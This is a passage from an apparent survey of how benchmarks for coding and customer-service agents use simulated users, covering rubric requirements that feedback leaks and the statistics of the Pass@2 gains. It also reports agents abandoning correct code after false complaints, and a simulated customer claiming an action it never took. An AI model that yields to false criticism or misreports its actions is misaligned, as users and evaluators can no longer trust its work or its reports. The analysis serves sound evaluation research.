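An explicit correction is a statement that the work is wrong or incomplete, while a nudge only implies doubt. Two corrections and one nudge add up to 2.2. New requests do not count against the agent.

Intent Coverage was between 0.70 and 0.72 for six of the seven agents tested, and 0.68 for the one built on GPT-5.5. The narrow range suggests that the simulator treated the agents alike, as a fair comparison requires. The level itself is harder to interpret, because a request can go unspoken either when the simulator fails to make it or when the agent has already done the work. Wu and colleagues offer the second explanation for GPT-5.5's lower figure.

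User Correction ranged from 1.38 for Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 63% of its runs, to 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7, which succeeded in 40%. Its correlation with the success rate across the seven agents was −0.92, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This is a small sample, and the two measures are not independent, because an agent that makes more mistakes also gives the user more to correct.

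### Replaying reasons and habits

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, argue that SWE-Together's simulator stays too close to the recorded messages. Their simulator writes new messages based on the recorded person's reasons. It stores each outcome the person wanted as an *intent*, with criteria for satisfying it and, where the recording shows them, conditions for raising or dropping it. An intent is *blocked* until the conditions for raising it hold, then *open* until the simulated user mentions it, when it becomes *raised*. It becomes *dropped* if it no longer applies, or *abandoned* if the agent stops making progress. After each agent turn, a language model judges whether the criteria and conditions are met, a program updates the states, and a language model writes the next message in the person's style.

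In one recorded session, a person asked an agent to make a command print its help text, then had the change reviewed. The review suggested adding a short hint, and the person asked for it. In one replay, the new agent's review didn't suggest a hint, so the simulated user never mentioned one. In another, the review did suggest a hint, and the simulated user asked for it.

To test whether simulators adapt properly, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. One had instructions to repeat actions that the real person had objected to, and the other to avoid them. The careful version should score higher, because it leaves less to correct. The score takes both success and effort into account:

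Score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

Both message counts leave out the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals and needs three later messages, while the real person sent five, its score is 0.8 × (5 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1), or 1.2.

With SWE-WhatIf's simulator, the careful version won 66% of the comparisons. With SWE-Together's, it won 56%, which was not clearly better than chance. In 96% of its replays, SWE-Together's simulator at least once let the agent continue where the real person had stepped in, compared with 6% for SWE-WhatIf's. But in 52% of its replays, SWE-WhatIf's simulator asked for work that the person had never requested. Kim and colleagues were testing their own design, and a language model labelled these errors, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The results still show the trade-off. A simulator that sticks to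 recorded messages may have nothing to say in a new situation, while one that writes its own may ask for too much.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) bases how its simulated users speak, but not what they want, on 20,859 recorded sessions with a company's internal coding assistant. It sorts the messages into eight personas. Each persona describes the problem clearly or vaguely, and offers no cause, a correct cause, an off-target one or a wrong one. Suppose a program exports dates a day early because it converts the time zone twice. A clear and correct user reports the early dates and asks about the double conversion. A vague and wrong user says that the export looks off and insists that the template is to blame.

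The persona can change from turn to turn, but UserSWE draws the whole sequence of personas in advance from patterns in the recordings, so every agent working on a task gets the same one. A separate *information pool* fixes the facts and guesses that the user may mention. The simulated user answers the agent's questions first, and otherwise raises the most serious visible failure. Because the process that builds the pool has access to the correct repair, a check removes any names that appear only in that repair. This user's knowledge is therefore closer to a reviewer's than to a replayed person's.

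Only 19% of the sessions that changed code opened with a clear description and a correct cause, and fewer than 1% kept that up for five turns in a row. Wu, Luo and colleagues compared this ideal user with the changing one on 50 tasks, using a score from 0 to 1 that rewards early repairs. GPT-6-Astra scored 0.66 with the ideal user and 0.58 with the changing one, while Kimi-K3 scored 0.43 with the ideal user and 0.47 with the changing one. The way a user words the same problem can therefore affect agents differently.

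### What each kind would say about one unfinished page

Suppose the agent reports that the parent's draughts game is ready. The pieces move correctly, but they are too small for a six-year-old to tap. A piece that reaches the far row never becomes a king, and nothing happens when somebody wins.

| Kind | Likely response | What the test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Thanks the agent, and mentions the child only if the agent asks who will play | Whether the agent asks good questions |
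| Reviewer | Points out that the program never checks whether a piece has reached the far row | Whether the agent can use criticism |
| Acceptance tester | Rejects the page and lists the piece size, the kings and the missing result | Whether the agent can meet a specification after learning where it fell short |
| Replayed person | Asks for bigger pieces, if the real parent did so at this stage | How much effort the agent spares the user |

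A customer like the one in τ-bench sees only the agent's message, so the customer's thanks do not show that the page is good. If the page then fails its final check, the result does not distinguish the agent's failure to ask about the child from its failure to account for kings in draughts, which it should have known about without asking. A record of the agent's questions, like the one in AppWorld-UL, would separate the two.

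The reviewer would probably catch the missing kings, since the correct solution includes them, but it might overlook the size of the pieces unless the full task mentioned the child. Similarly, the tester has no grounds for rejecting a game without kings if its rubric has no item about them.

The replayed person is the hardest simulated user to predict. If the agent in the recording got the kings right, the real parent would never have mentioned them. When the agent being tested gets them wrong, SWE-Together's simulator would then have no recorded complaint to send, although any parent would notice the fault within a game or two. SWE-WhatIf's simulator might object, because it can use results that the person accepted without comment as criteria. Both would struggle to notice the small pieces, since they read messages and code changes but never see the screen. An agent could therefore finish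 this page with a User Correction of zero because the simulated user missed the faults, so a low count is a good sign only if the separate score for the finished work is high.

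## When feedback reveals what the grader is looking for

The first of the six premises is that feedback does not give the agent what the test is meant to measure. Whether this holds depends on what the feedback contains. Suppose an agent builds a draughts game in which pieces can slide off the board. A user who points this out is correcting a mistake, since anyone who knows the rules could have caught it. Now suppose the user never mentioned a colour but rejects the game because the board should be green. The user is adding a requirement, not correcting a mistake, so a green board in the next version shows only that the agent can follow an instruction.

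In SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues do not count new requirements as corrections. AgencyBench does not make this distinction, so a missed rubric item lowers the score equally whether the agent overlooked it or had no chance to know about it.

### Requirements that appear only in the rubric

In the first Gomoku task, for example, the agent can learn about some of the four rubric items from the query and the list of deliverables.

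| Rubric item | Main requirements | Could the agent know? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | A centred board, 640 pixels wide, with 15 × 15 markers | Yes, apart from the exact tolerances |
| Controls | A start button near the point (96, 96), and a legend about 80 pixels from the bottom of the board | No. The agent reads only that the button is "prominent" and the legend goes beneath the board |
| Page structure | 225 elements of the class "intersection", each labelled with its coordinate | No |
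| Set-up function | Calling the function twice still leaves one board | Not stated, but a careful programmer might guard against it |

Suppose an agent meets the first and last of the four items. If each item counts equally, the agent scores 50% and misses the 60% pass mark. A simulated user that follows its prompt then lists the other two items and explains how to meet them. The agent moves the button, renames a class, and passes. Either change alone would have been enough, since it would have raised the score to 75%.

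The second attempt in this example tests only whether the agent can copy a number or a name into a file. The agent could not have found the fault itself, because nothing in its instructions made the first version wrong. None of the tools that Li and colleagues list lets it ask the user a question, so it can learn about a hidden requirement only by failing.

This interpretation is based on the scenario printed in the paper's appendix. Li and colleagues do not make it themselves, and the files in the benchmark's repository may word the task differently. The later Gomoku tasks contain similar details, though. In the second, the ring around the latest stone must be about 26 pixels across and have a particular identifier. In the third, the banner that announces the winner must also have a particular identifier. In the fifth, a sidebar must be about 260 pixels wide and sit about 60 pixels from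 the right edge. The agent's instructions mention the ring, the banner and the sidebar, but not these sizes, identifiers or positions.

One scenario out of 32 is not enough to show how common the problem is. Auditors could find out by checking every rubric item against the query and deliverables for its task. Where hidden details occur, they lower every model's first-attempt score and then make the next attempt look like an improvement.

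### What the second round gained

Li and colleagues measure what they call self-correction as the percentage rise from Pass@1 to Pass@2. Kimi-K2-Thinking has the largest rise of the nine models, at 300%. But the same gain produces a larger percentage rise for a model that starts lower. If the rates count whole scenarios, as they appear to, Kimi-K2-Thinking went from two passes to eight, while GPT-5.2 went from nine to 17. GPT-5.2 then gained more scenarios, though its published rise is only 89%.

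A fairer measure is the share of scenarios that failed at Pass@1 and passed at Pass@2. The table gives this share with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts using Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Published rise | Failures that became passes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 17 | 89% | 8 of 23 (35%) | 19–55% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 7 | 13 | 86% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 11–43% |
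| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 2 | 8 | 300% | 6 of 30 (20%) | 10–37% |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 5 | 9 | 80% | 4 of 27 (15%) | 6–32% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 9 | 12 | 33% | 3 of 23 (13%) | 5–32% |
| GLM-4.6 | 9 | 12 | 33% | 3 of 23 (13%) | 5–32% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 8 | 10 | 25% | 2 of 24 (8%) | 2–26% |
| Qwen-3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 1 | 3 | 200% | 2 of 31 (6%) | 2–21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 0 of 29 (0%) | 0–12% |

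Most of the intervals overlap heavily. Li and colleagues contrast GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, which start with equal scores, as examples of strong and weak self-correction. But if the two models were equally good at repair, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in six (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.17). Nine models make 36 pairs, so a few will differ by chance. After a Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple comparisons, only GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have statistically different repair rates. On Pass@2, GPT-5.2 is clearly ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3-235B-A22B-Thinking, and no other pair is statistically distinguishable.

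These tests treat the models' results as independent, although all nine models worked on the same scenarios. Results for each scenario would allow a more precise paired comparison, but Li and colleagues do not report them. Counting whole scenarios also hides partial progress. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have fixed some tasks after feedback but still failed every scenario because of other tasks, so its result of zero is weak support for the claim that it persists in its errors despite criticism.

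### Three causes behind one gain

Even a gain that is clearly real does not explain itself. At least three things change between the first submission and the next.

The agent gets a *second try*. Li and colleagues ran the agents at a temperature of 0.7, so their output varies, and a second attempt may succeed where the first was unlucky. The effect can be large when a scenario passes only if all its tasks do. If a scenario has four tasks and the agent passes each 70% of the time, it passes all four in 0.7⁴ of cases, or 24%. If it may repeat each failed task once, without feedback, its chance on each task rises to 91% and its chance on the scenario to 0.91⁴, or 69%. That is a bigger jump than any model made in AgencyBench. The calculation assumes that each retry is independent of the first attempt. A real agent that has misread the task will probably misread it again, so the true effect is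 smaller, though the published figures do not show by how much.

Only pages that fail get a second try, and each new try is marked again. If the pass mark is 6, a page that deserved a 6 but received a 5 can still pass later, but one that received a 6 when it deserved a 5 keeps its pass. Marking errors near the pass mark can therefore only add passes in later rounds.

The agent also gets *new information*, such as the position of the start button. And it may *self-correct* in the ordinary sense, by working out from an incomplete complaint what went wrong and how to fix it. Only improvement that comes from self-correction is evidence of the ability that Li and colleagues describe. Their prompt leaves little room for it, since the simulated user has to give explicit instructions for the fix.

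### Customers who say too much

A simulated user can disclose information by accident as well as by design. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, September 2026) measured how often accidental disclosure happens in the τ-bench family of customer-service tests. In these tests, the customer's written instructions include releasing information gradually and only when the agent asks for it.

Jain and Sandhu used GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout and had seven different models play the customer. Each model played the customer in the same 375 tasks: 114 for a telephone company, 114 for a shop, 97 for a bank and 50 for an airline. The *reward* is the benchmark's usual score for whether the agent completed the task. They separately scored how faithfully the customer followed its written instructions.

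For this second score, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, each tied to an exact passage in the instructions. GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer. The *User Fidelity Score* is the share of conversations in which the customer met every criterion that applied. This is a strict standard, since a customer that meets each of six independent criteria 97% of the time scores only about 83%.

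The agent's results varied considerably with which model played the customer. On the same tasks, its mean reward was 0.644 with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.796 with Gemini-3.5-Flash, a difference of 15.2 points. In the shop alone, the range across customers was almost 30 points. Each customer tried each task only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole spread, because the standard error of each mean is only about two points.

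The customer also broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. The most common violation was disclosing information too early, with 480 cases, while the customer strayed from its goal in 134. In one telephone task, the customer opened by giving a name and number before the agent had asked for either. In another kind of violation, a customer said it was switching off airplane mode but never did.

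These failures had very different effects on the reward. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without each failure, separately for each customer and type of business. When the customer strayed from its goal, the agent's pass rate was 0.515 lower on average. When the customer disclosed information early, it was only 0.043 lower, and the direction varied from case to case. Among successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions in those with early disclosure, so it earned the same reward for gathering less information.

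This makes disclosure hard to detect from the agent's reward alone. The agent earned the same reward, 0.947, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the telephone customer, but the customers' fidelity scores were 0.474 and 0.737 respectively. Gemini-3.5-Flash was the most faithful customer at 0.864, but Gemma-31B scored 0.845 at about a third of the cost, under two cents per conversation.

Disclosure had little effect on pass rates in τ-bench, but that is no reason to expect the same in AgencyBench. GPT-5.5 would probably have asked for the telephone number anyway, so receiving it early saved a step without changing the outcome. In AgencyBench, an agent can't ask the simulated user for the position of a button, so disclosure may well decide whether the agent passes.

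The exact figures deserve caution. The same model wrote and applied the criteria, so it could have repeated any misreading of the instructions when grading. One of the two authors checked ten tasks in full and 50 further criteria or judgements, without blinding. A mechanical check of 658 telephone conversations found 54 in which the customer failed to take a required action. The model grader had passed every criterion in 23 of these, so it misses some violations, although adding this check would not have changed the ranking of customers on the telephone tasks. The tool-call result comes from comparing conversations that happened to differ, rather than from an experiment that controlled when customers disclosed information. The study also tested only one agent, so it cannot show whether disclosure helps some agents more than others.

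### Why a client's criticism belongs in the test

There is a good case for giving agents detailed feedback. Real clients say what is wrong, and contractors are more valuable if they use criticism well. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repair software through conversation, cites Baumann and colleagues' finding that users correct or reject a coding agent's output 44% of the time. Agents asked for clarification only 1–2% of the time. If people work with agents mostly by correcting them, a benchmark without any correction would leave out much of the job.

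Clients also add requirements late, often because they only discover what they want when they see a draft. Fitting a new demand into existing work without breaking anything is a useful skill for an agent. AgencyBench tests this too, because each later task repeats the earlier layout requirements.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses recorded conversations to compare answers a model revises with the user's feedback and answers it revises from the conversation alone. If the title is right and feedback carries something the model cannot detect by itself, a test without feedback would miss something important. But success after feedback would also be poor evidence that the model could have found the fault unaided.

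The defence also does not justify treating the number of attempts as a measure of independence, as Li and colleagues do when they write that fewer attempts imply "stronger autonomy". An agent may need a second attempt only because the first brief was incomplete. The defence fits some rubric items better than others. A client might ask for the button in the top left corner, but no client would look at a game and ask for 225 elements of the class "intersection", a requirement that exists to make the game easier to check with a script.

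### Experiments that could separate the causes

An evaluator can separate the causes by giving the agent different amounts of help after the same failure. The conditions for the Gomoku board might look like this.

| After a failed attempt, the agent receives | Example | What the condition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Another attempt and no message | Nothing | The benefit of more time and better luck |
| A bare rejection | The board is not acceptable | Knowing that something is wrong |
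| Symptoms only | The start button is in the wrong place | A place to look, but not the repair |
| Full feedback | Put the button at (96, 96) | The requirement and the repair |

If 10 of 50 failed tasks pass after a retry without feedback and 30 pass after full feedback, the feedback accounts for 20 of the 30 passes. As a further control, evaluators can leave some rubric items out of the feedback and score them separately. The agent may improve on the items the simulated user mentioned only because it was told about them, while improvement on the omitted items suggests that it checked its work more widely.

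Li and colleagues report none of these controls, but other studies have run parts of the set.

Pan and colleagues came closest to testing the silent retry. In one condition of their experiment with shortened programming problems, the models retried with only their own criticism to guide them. The table gives the share of test cases passed, averaged over the models. LiveCodeBench contains problems too recent for most of the models to have seen in training, and ClassEval requires larger units of code.

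| Condition | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem, one attempt | 34% | 70% | 71% |
| Short version, own criticism only | 3% | 27% | 48% |
| Short version, rewritten question | 29% | 18% | 69% |
| Short version, one sentence of feedback | 27% | 61% | 64% |
| Short version, a paragraph of feedback | 38% | 66% | 68% |
| Short version, comments on the code | 43% | 63% | 76% |

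Extra attempts did little to make up for missing information, as the second row shows. The rewritten question is especially useful for separating the causes because it restores missing details without criticising the code. It closed about 85% of the gap between self-criticism and the full problem on APPS, and about 91% on ClassEval. Most of the recovery on these benchmarks could therefore come from learning the requirements, with little need for a diagnosis of the errors.

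LiveCodeBench is an exception, since the rewritten question did worse than self-criticism while even one sentence of feedback did far better. Pan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes recognise a well-known problem from the rewritten question, which is less likely with recent problems. If so, part of the recovery on the older problems came from memory. The study also did not give models both the full problem and five attempts, so it cannot show how much a second try helps when the brief is complete, which is what matters for AgencyBench. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might make better use of self-criticism.

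King and Flanigan instead gave their simulated user the full text of a real problem report, but not the solution or the tests. The agent starts with a vague request. On 50 problems, they compared this user with one that answered every later message by saying that the user was not available.

| Model | Problems solved with replies | Without replies | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 40% | −28 |
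| GPT-5 | 58% | 44% | −14 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 38% | 26% | −12 |
| Devstral 2 Small | 42% | 32% | −10 |

With only 50 problems, the smaller drops amount to five to seven problems each, and only GPT-5-mini's drop is clear on its own, but all four scores fell. This confirms that the agents need information from the conversation, as they should in a test of whether they ask for it. King and Flanigan's setup also suggests a good rule for simulated users. Their user can reveal only what an ordinary benchmark would have told the agent at the start, so even a talkative user cannot reveal how the grader works.

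It is harder to measure how much a knowledgeable reviewer gives away. In *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), a benchmark of programming with feedback, GPT-4o compared each attempt with a correct solution and commented on it. One model solved 46.0% of problems without feedback, 70.0% with these comments, and 97.9% when given the correct solution itself. *ConvCodeWorld* concludes that the comments were unlikely to be direct copies of the solution, because they helped less, but they could still have copied parts of it. The study also checked for leaks by looking for comments that referred to the "ground truth code", but this check would miss a comment that repeated the crucial line without that phrase.

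The intermediate conditions are rarer. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) studies agents that learn from one round of feedback per task. One of its conditions keeps the numerical score but removes the comment, and another withholds both on half the tasks. Either could serve as a model for the bare rejection. The error messages of failed tests are another possible baseline. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a weaker coding model given only these messages recovered 45% of the tasks it retried, compared with 58% when a simulated user also commented.

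*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows what can happen when an agent can see part of the grading material. The study gives coding agents a series of requests and compares how well they build on earlier code written by an agent or by people. In the first run, the agent could read the tests for earlier requests, which were left in the project. In the second run, those tests were hidden. The tests for the new request were hidden in both runs. For the two models with clean runs in both conditions, the visible tests raised scores by four to five percentage points. Scores rose for both kinds of earlier code, and the gap between them hardly changed.

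Disclosure can thus inflate scores without spoiling a comparison, provided that it helps both sides equally. When AgencyBench is used to compare models, the help may be unequal, because an agent that fails more often also receives more of the rubric. Evaluators could test the effect with existing tasks by saving the agent's files after each failed submission, restarting from the same files under each condition, and counting how many tasks then pass. For requirements like the button's position, they could more simply state them in the query.

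## Whether the feedback is correct and as useful as a person's

Some direct evidence supports the second premise, that the feedback is correct. Li and colleagues checked their simulated user on 50 randomly chosen runs. Four experts wrote down why the agent had failed each unmet rubric item. Four others then rated how well the simulated user's feedback matched those reasons, from 0 (highly inconsistent) to 5 (highly consistent). The average was 4.69, and Li and colleagues conclude that the simulated user is a reliable substitute for human experts.

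The result shows that the model explains an unmet item much as an expert would, but the average doesn't show how bad the exceptions are. It would be 4.69 if 69% of the ratings were 5 and the rest 4, but also if 94% were 5 and 6% were 0, which would mean that about one explanation in 16 was completely wrong. Li and colleagues do not report the spread of the ratings, or how well one expert's reasons match another's.

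The experts also started from items already marked as unmet, and Li and colleagues do not say who marked them. If the automated judge did, the experts were explaining its verdicts without checking them. The raters compared texts, so their ratings cannot show whether the agent repaired its work better after reading the feedback. Because the reasons came from experts working through a rubric, the match is not evidence that an ordinary user would raise the same points.

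Feedback that people like can still be poor. *DPO-F+* (2025), a method for tuning a model's advice on faulty code to developers' preferences, improved both the advice and the repairs on average. But in 98% of the cases where it did worse than the methods it was compared with, the advice covered what to change but did not explicitly describe what was wrong with the code.

### How a judge's mistake becomes a complaint

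AgencyBench's simulated user uses the judge's comment to identify which items the agent failed, but its prompt has no instruction to check whether the comment is true. It might find a mistake in the comment when it reads the files, but it has to reject the submission either way.

The two judges disagreed about the size of the first Gomoku board, for example. If the text judge was wrong to call it too small, the simulated user would tell the agent to enlarge it unnecessarily. False complaints can also come from missing evidence. If the test script never presses a working "redo" button, the vision judge gives no credit for it, and the simulated user may ask the agent to fix it.

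Even a fairly accurate judge can produce many false complaints, because it has many chances to make one. Suppose a submission meets five of ten rubric items, and the judge wrongly fails 10% of the items that are met. The chance of at least one false complaint is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Such errors can also cause the rejection itself. A submission that meets six of ten items should pass, but at the same error rate, the judge would mark at least one of those six as unmet in 47% of cases (1 − 0.9⁶). The agent would then have to revise work that deserved to pass, unless the judge also credited an unmet item by mistake.

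Errors in the agent's favour add up over the rounds. If the judge wrongly passes 15% of bad submissions, and the agent's second version is as bad as its first, the judge would pass 1 − 0.85², or 28%, of these submissions within two rounds.

These calculations assume that the errors are independent, which is unlikely when the same model marks nearly the same files twice. If the judge always repeated its first verdict, the share of wrong passes would stay at 15%. If it failed either all five met items or none of them, the chance of any false complaint would be only 10%, but the agent would then receive five at once. The error rates here are illustrative and don't show how accurate judges actually are.

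### What agents do with a false complaint

The damage from mistaken feedback depends on how readily the agent gives in to it. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) distinguishes a *false reversal*, in which mistaken criticism leads the agent to break something that was right, from a *missed correction*, in which the agent leaves a real fault in place despite valid criticism. In one example, an agent's code passes all 153 tests, but the user complains without naming a case that fails. The agent rewrites the code, and the new version fails three of the tests.

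Bui measured how often five Gemini models made false reversals after mistaken criticism.

| Model | Code patches | Professional reports | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 93% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 100% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13% | 53% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13% | 27% | 20% |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 9% | 0% | 8% |

The figures for reports come from only 20 scenarios, but the models differ widely on all three kinds of work. The same false complaints would therefore lower some agents' scores much more than others', and could change their ranking. This may be fair if the test is meant to reward agents that reject users' false complaints. But AgencyBench does not record which complaints were false, so its scores cannot separate this ability from skill at fixing real mistakes.

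Telling an agent to be stubborn reduces false reversals, but it also makes the agent reject valid hints. Bui instead had the agent list its main claims, its evidence and its confidence before it read the criticism. False reversals on the code patches fell to between 0% and 0.2%. Writing the same list after reading the criticism helped very little.

An agent in AgencyBench may gain nothing by leaving its work unchanged when the feedback is wrong, because the judge can repeat its mistake when it marks that work. Li and colleagues describe no way for the agent to dispute a verdict. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules and checks whether the agent follows them. In this system, the agent can appeal once per delivery by presenting evidence, and a separate model call reviews the judgment.

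Developers regularly dispute a model's criticism. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers respond to code reviews written by agents, counted 114 discussions in which developers accepted the feedback and 67 in which they called it incorrect. In one of the 67, the agent had reported a grammar mistake in a message that was already correct. Developers may ignore many comments, so these counts do not give an error rate for all agent-written reviews, but they show that false complaints are common in practice.

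### Feedback from a running program

A simulated user could make fewer false complaints if it tested the program itself. WatchPoint does this for web development, using the benchmark Web-Bench, which has 50 projects, each a chain of 20 tasks with fixed tests. The agent gets two attempts at each task, and if both fail, it forfeits the remaining tasks in the chain.

After a first failure, a language model writes two scripts. One opens the page in a browser, clicks on it and reads properties such as layout and text. The other inspects files and servers. Each script runs once, and the agent receives the raw output and the test errors. For example, if a row of cards wraps in the wrong direction, the output might be "flex-wrap: wrap" where the test expected "wrap-reverse".

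WatchPoint's developers switched it on for 28 projects where they expected inspecting the page to help most. The coding model was MiniMax M2.7, and GLM-5 wrote the scripts. Of the 66 failed tasks that WatchPoint diagnosed, the agent passed 38 (57.6%) on the second attempt. In a separate run on the same kinds of project, the agent was given only the test errors and recovered 45.1% of failed tasks. On projects where WatchPoint was off in both runs, the recovery rates were almost identical, at 45.9% and 46.2%.

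This suggests that the feedback helped, but the evidence is limited. If the run without WatchPoint retried about 70 tasks, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The browser script also produced a usable observation for only 36 of the 66 tasks, compared with 59 for the script that inspected files and servers, so more of the gain may have come from inspecting files and servers than from looking at the page. For seven tasks, neither script produced a usable observation, and the agent had only the test errors. Across all 1,000 tasks, the pass rate after two attempts rose only from 26.6% to 28.1%.

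An earlier version used a fixed script to collect observations and had GLM-5 explain them to the agent. With this feedback, the agent passed 4 of the project's 20 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 11 without feedback. In one task, the agent had added two memory buttons to a calculator, and its work had only a small display fault. The script connected to the wrong address, and GLM-5 wrongly reported that the page showed a blog, that a button was missing and that the server had failed critically. The agent abandoned its work and spent more than 40 steps on faults that did not exist.

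The developers then removed the explanation step, so the model still chooses what to measure but no longer interprets the result. This prevents invented explanations, but the script can still measure the wrong thing. In a drawing project, the new version reported errors from the wrong port, the numbered channel through which a program connects to a server. The agent spent all 30 of its steps changing shared configuration files and failed all 20 tasks, while the run without WatchPoint had passed 15. The developers attribute this drop partly to chance differences in the first attempt. More generally, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that if a check runs against the wrong version of a program, the agent may repair code that the check never ran.

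Stronger agents may have less to gain from such feedback. With GLM-5 as the coding model, the pass rate after two attempts was 44.5% when it received only test errors and 37.7% when it received feedback from scripts written by GPT-5.4. WatchPoint's developers suggest that extra diagnoses distract an agent that can learn enough from the errors alone. They also estimate that these rates can vary by chance by about six points between runs, so a drop of 6.8 points is weak evidence of harm.

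### Why equal recovery does not mean equal feedback

WatchPoint's developers also compared its feedback with that of two graduate students who had taken courses in web development. The students worked on five simple projects with the same coding model, MiniMax M2.7. After each failure, they opened the page and typed what they saw. The agent recovered 4 of 9 tasks (44%) after student A's comments and 8 of 13 (62%) after student B's. The combined rate was 12 of 22 (54.5%), which the developers describe as comparable to WatchPoint's 57.6%.

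The agent received the test errors along with the comment on every retry, and in the earlier run the errors alone were enough for 45% of tasks. The agent passed one calculator task on the next attempt after Student A wrote "I think it's fine", but it failed again on another page after the same student described exactly how three items were arranged wrongly. A recovery rate therefore measures the combined effect of the test errors, the second try and the comment.

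The sample is also too small to establish that the rates are equal. With 12 recoveries in 22 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the students' rate runs from 35% to 73%, so their comments could have added nothing to the test errors or helped much more than WatchPoint did. Two of the 22 tasks came from a project whose page the students could not open. Without those two, the students' rate is 60%.

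The developers also compared the number of tasks completed on the four projects that the students could open.

| Project | Test errors only | WatchPoint | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 10 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Chart | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Page layout | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Form | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Total out of 80 | 25 | 33 | 28 | 33 |

WatchPoint and student B tie only if the calculator project is counted. The list of results by project marks WatchPoint as switched off for that project, although an appendix includes observations from a calculator task. Without the calculator, student B leads by 28 tasks to 21, which removes the main evidence that WatchPoint matches the better of the two students. This doesn't show that people give better feedback, because a single early failure can make an agent fail most of a project.

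Even if a large study found equal recovery rates, it would show only that the two kinds of feedback were equally useful to that agent. Student B wrote about missing input fields and stars that did not respond properly to clicks, while WatchPoint reported the values of layout properties, which few customers would know. An agent that has trouble interpreting customers' complaints might do well with WatchPoint's feedback and badly with student B's.

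### Whether people would make the same criticisms

A more direct test is to compare simulated criticism with what people wrote. Zhou, Guo and colleagues did this with records of five AI researchers working with agents. They chose 357 moments when a researcher had corrected the agent and 433 similar moments when the researcher had not. At each moment, the simulated user had to decide whether to correct the agent and, if so, what to say.

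| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.953 | Share of the researchers' corrections where the simulator also made one |
| Specificity | 0.940 | Share of the other moments where the simulator stayed silent |
| Precision | 0.864 | Share of the simulator's corrections made where the researcher had made one |
| Rule recall | 0.668 | Share of the researchers' corrections where the simulator raised the same underlying preference |

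The simulator was therefore good at judging when to object, but about a third of the time it missed the researcher's point. An agent that followed its feedback would often change the wrong thing. The test covers lasting preferences, such as wanting temporary files deleted, so it is weaker evidence of whether a simulator can spot a broken feature.

The precision also depends on how often people make corrections, which was at 45% of moments in this sample. If people made corrections at only 14% of moments and the simulator's recall and specificity stayed the same, about 28% of its corrections would come when the person had no complaint.

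Kim and colleagues had a model rate how closely simulated replies matched the content and style of real users' replies to coding agents. Their simulator scored highest, with 53 out of 100 for single replies and 45 when it wrote three in a row. SWE-Together's simulator scored 51 and 40, even though its prompt contained the real user's later messages word for word. A score of 53 is hard to judge without knowing how closely two replies by the same person would match.

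Training on real conversations might bring simulated criticism closer to what people say. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer from each user's next message what the user had thought of the previous answer, including a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the user was criticising it. Gemini labelled 14% of the messages as criticism and 1% as praise, and most users moved on without saying what they thought of the answer.

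Naous and colleagues then trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model to write such an assessment before each message. They compared these with versions trained only on the messages and with ordinary models instructed to act as users. The table shows how often each simulator criticised the assistant when the real user had done so.

| Model | Instructed to act as a user | Trained on messages | Trained on messages and assessments |
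|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 59% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60% | 61% | 56% |

All of these simulators missed more than a third of the users' criticisms, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro when told to act as a user (65%). Training clearly helped the two smaller models, but the assessments did not make them notice more. Naous and colleagues suggest that the assessments make a simulator more cautious about criticising.

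Other models err in the opposite direction, by criticising too often. Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to act as a user, criticised the assistant in 73% of the cases where the user had. But only 38% of its criticisms came in those cases, which is hardly better than chance, since 37% of the test messages were criticisms. Training raised the share of correctly timed criticisms from 38% to at least 97%.

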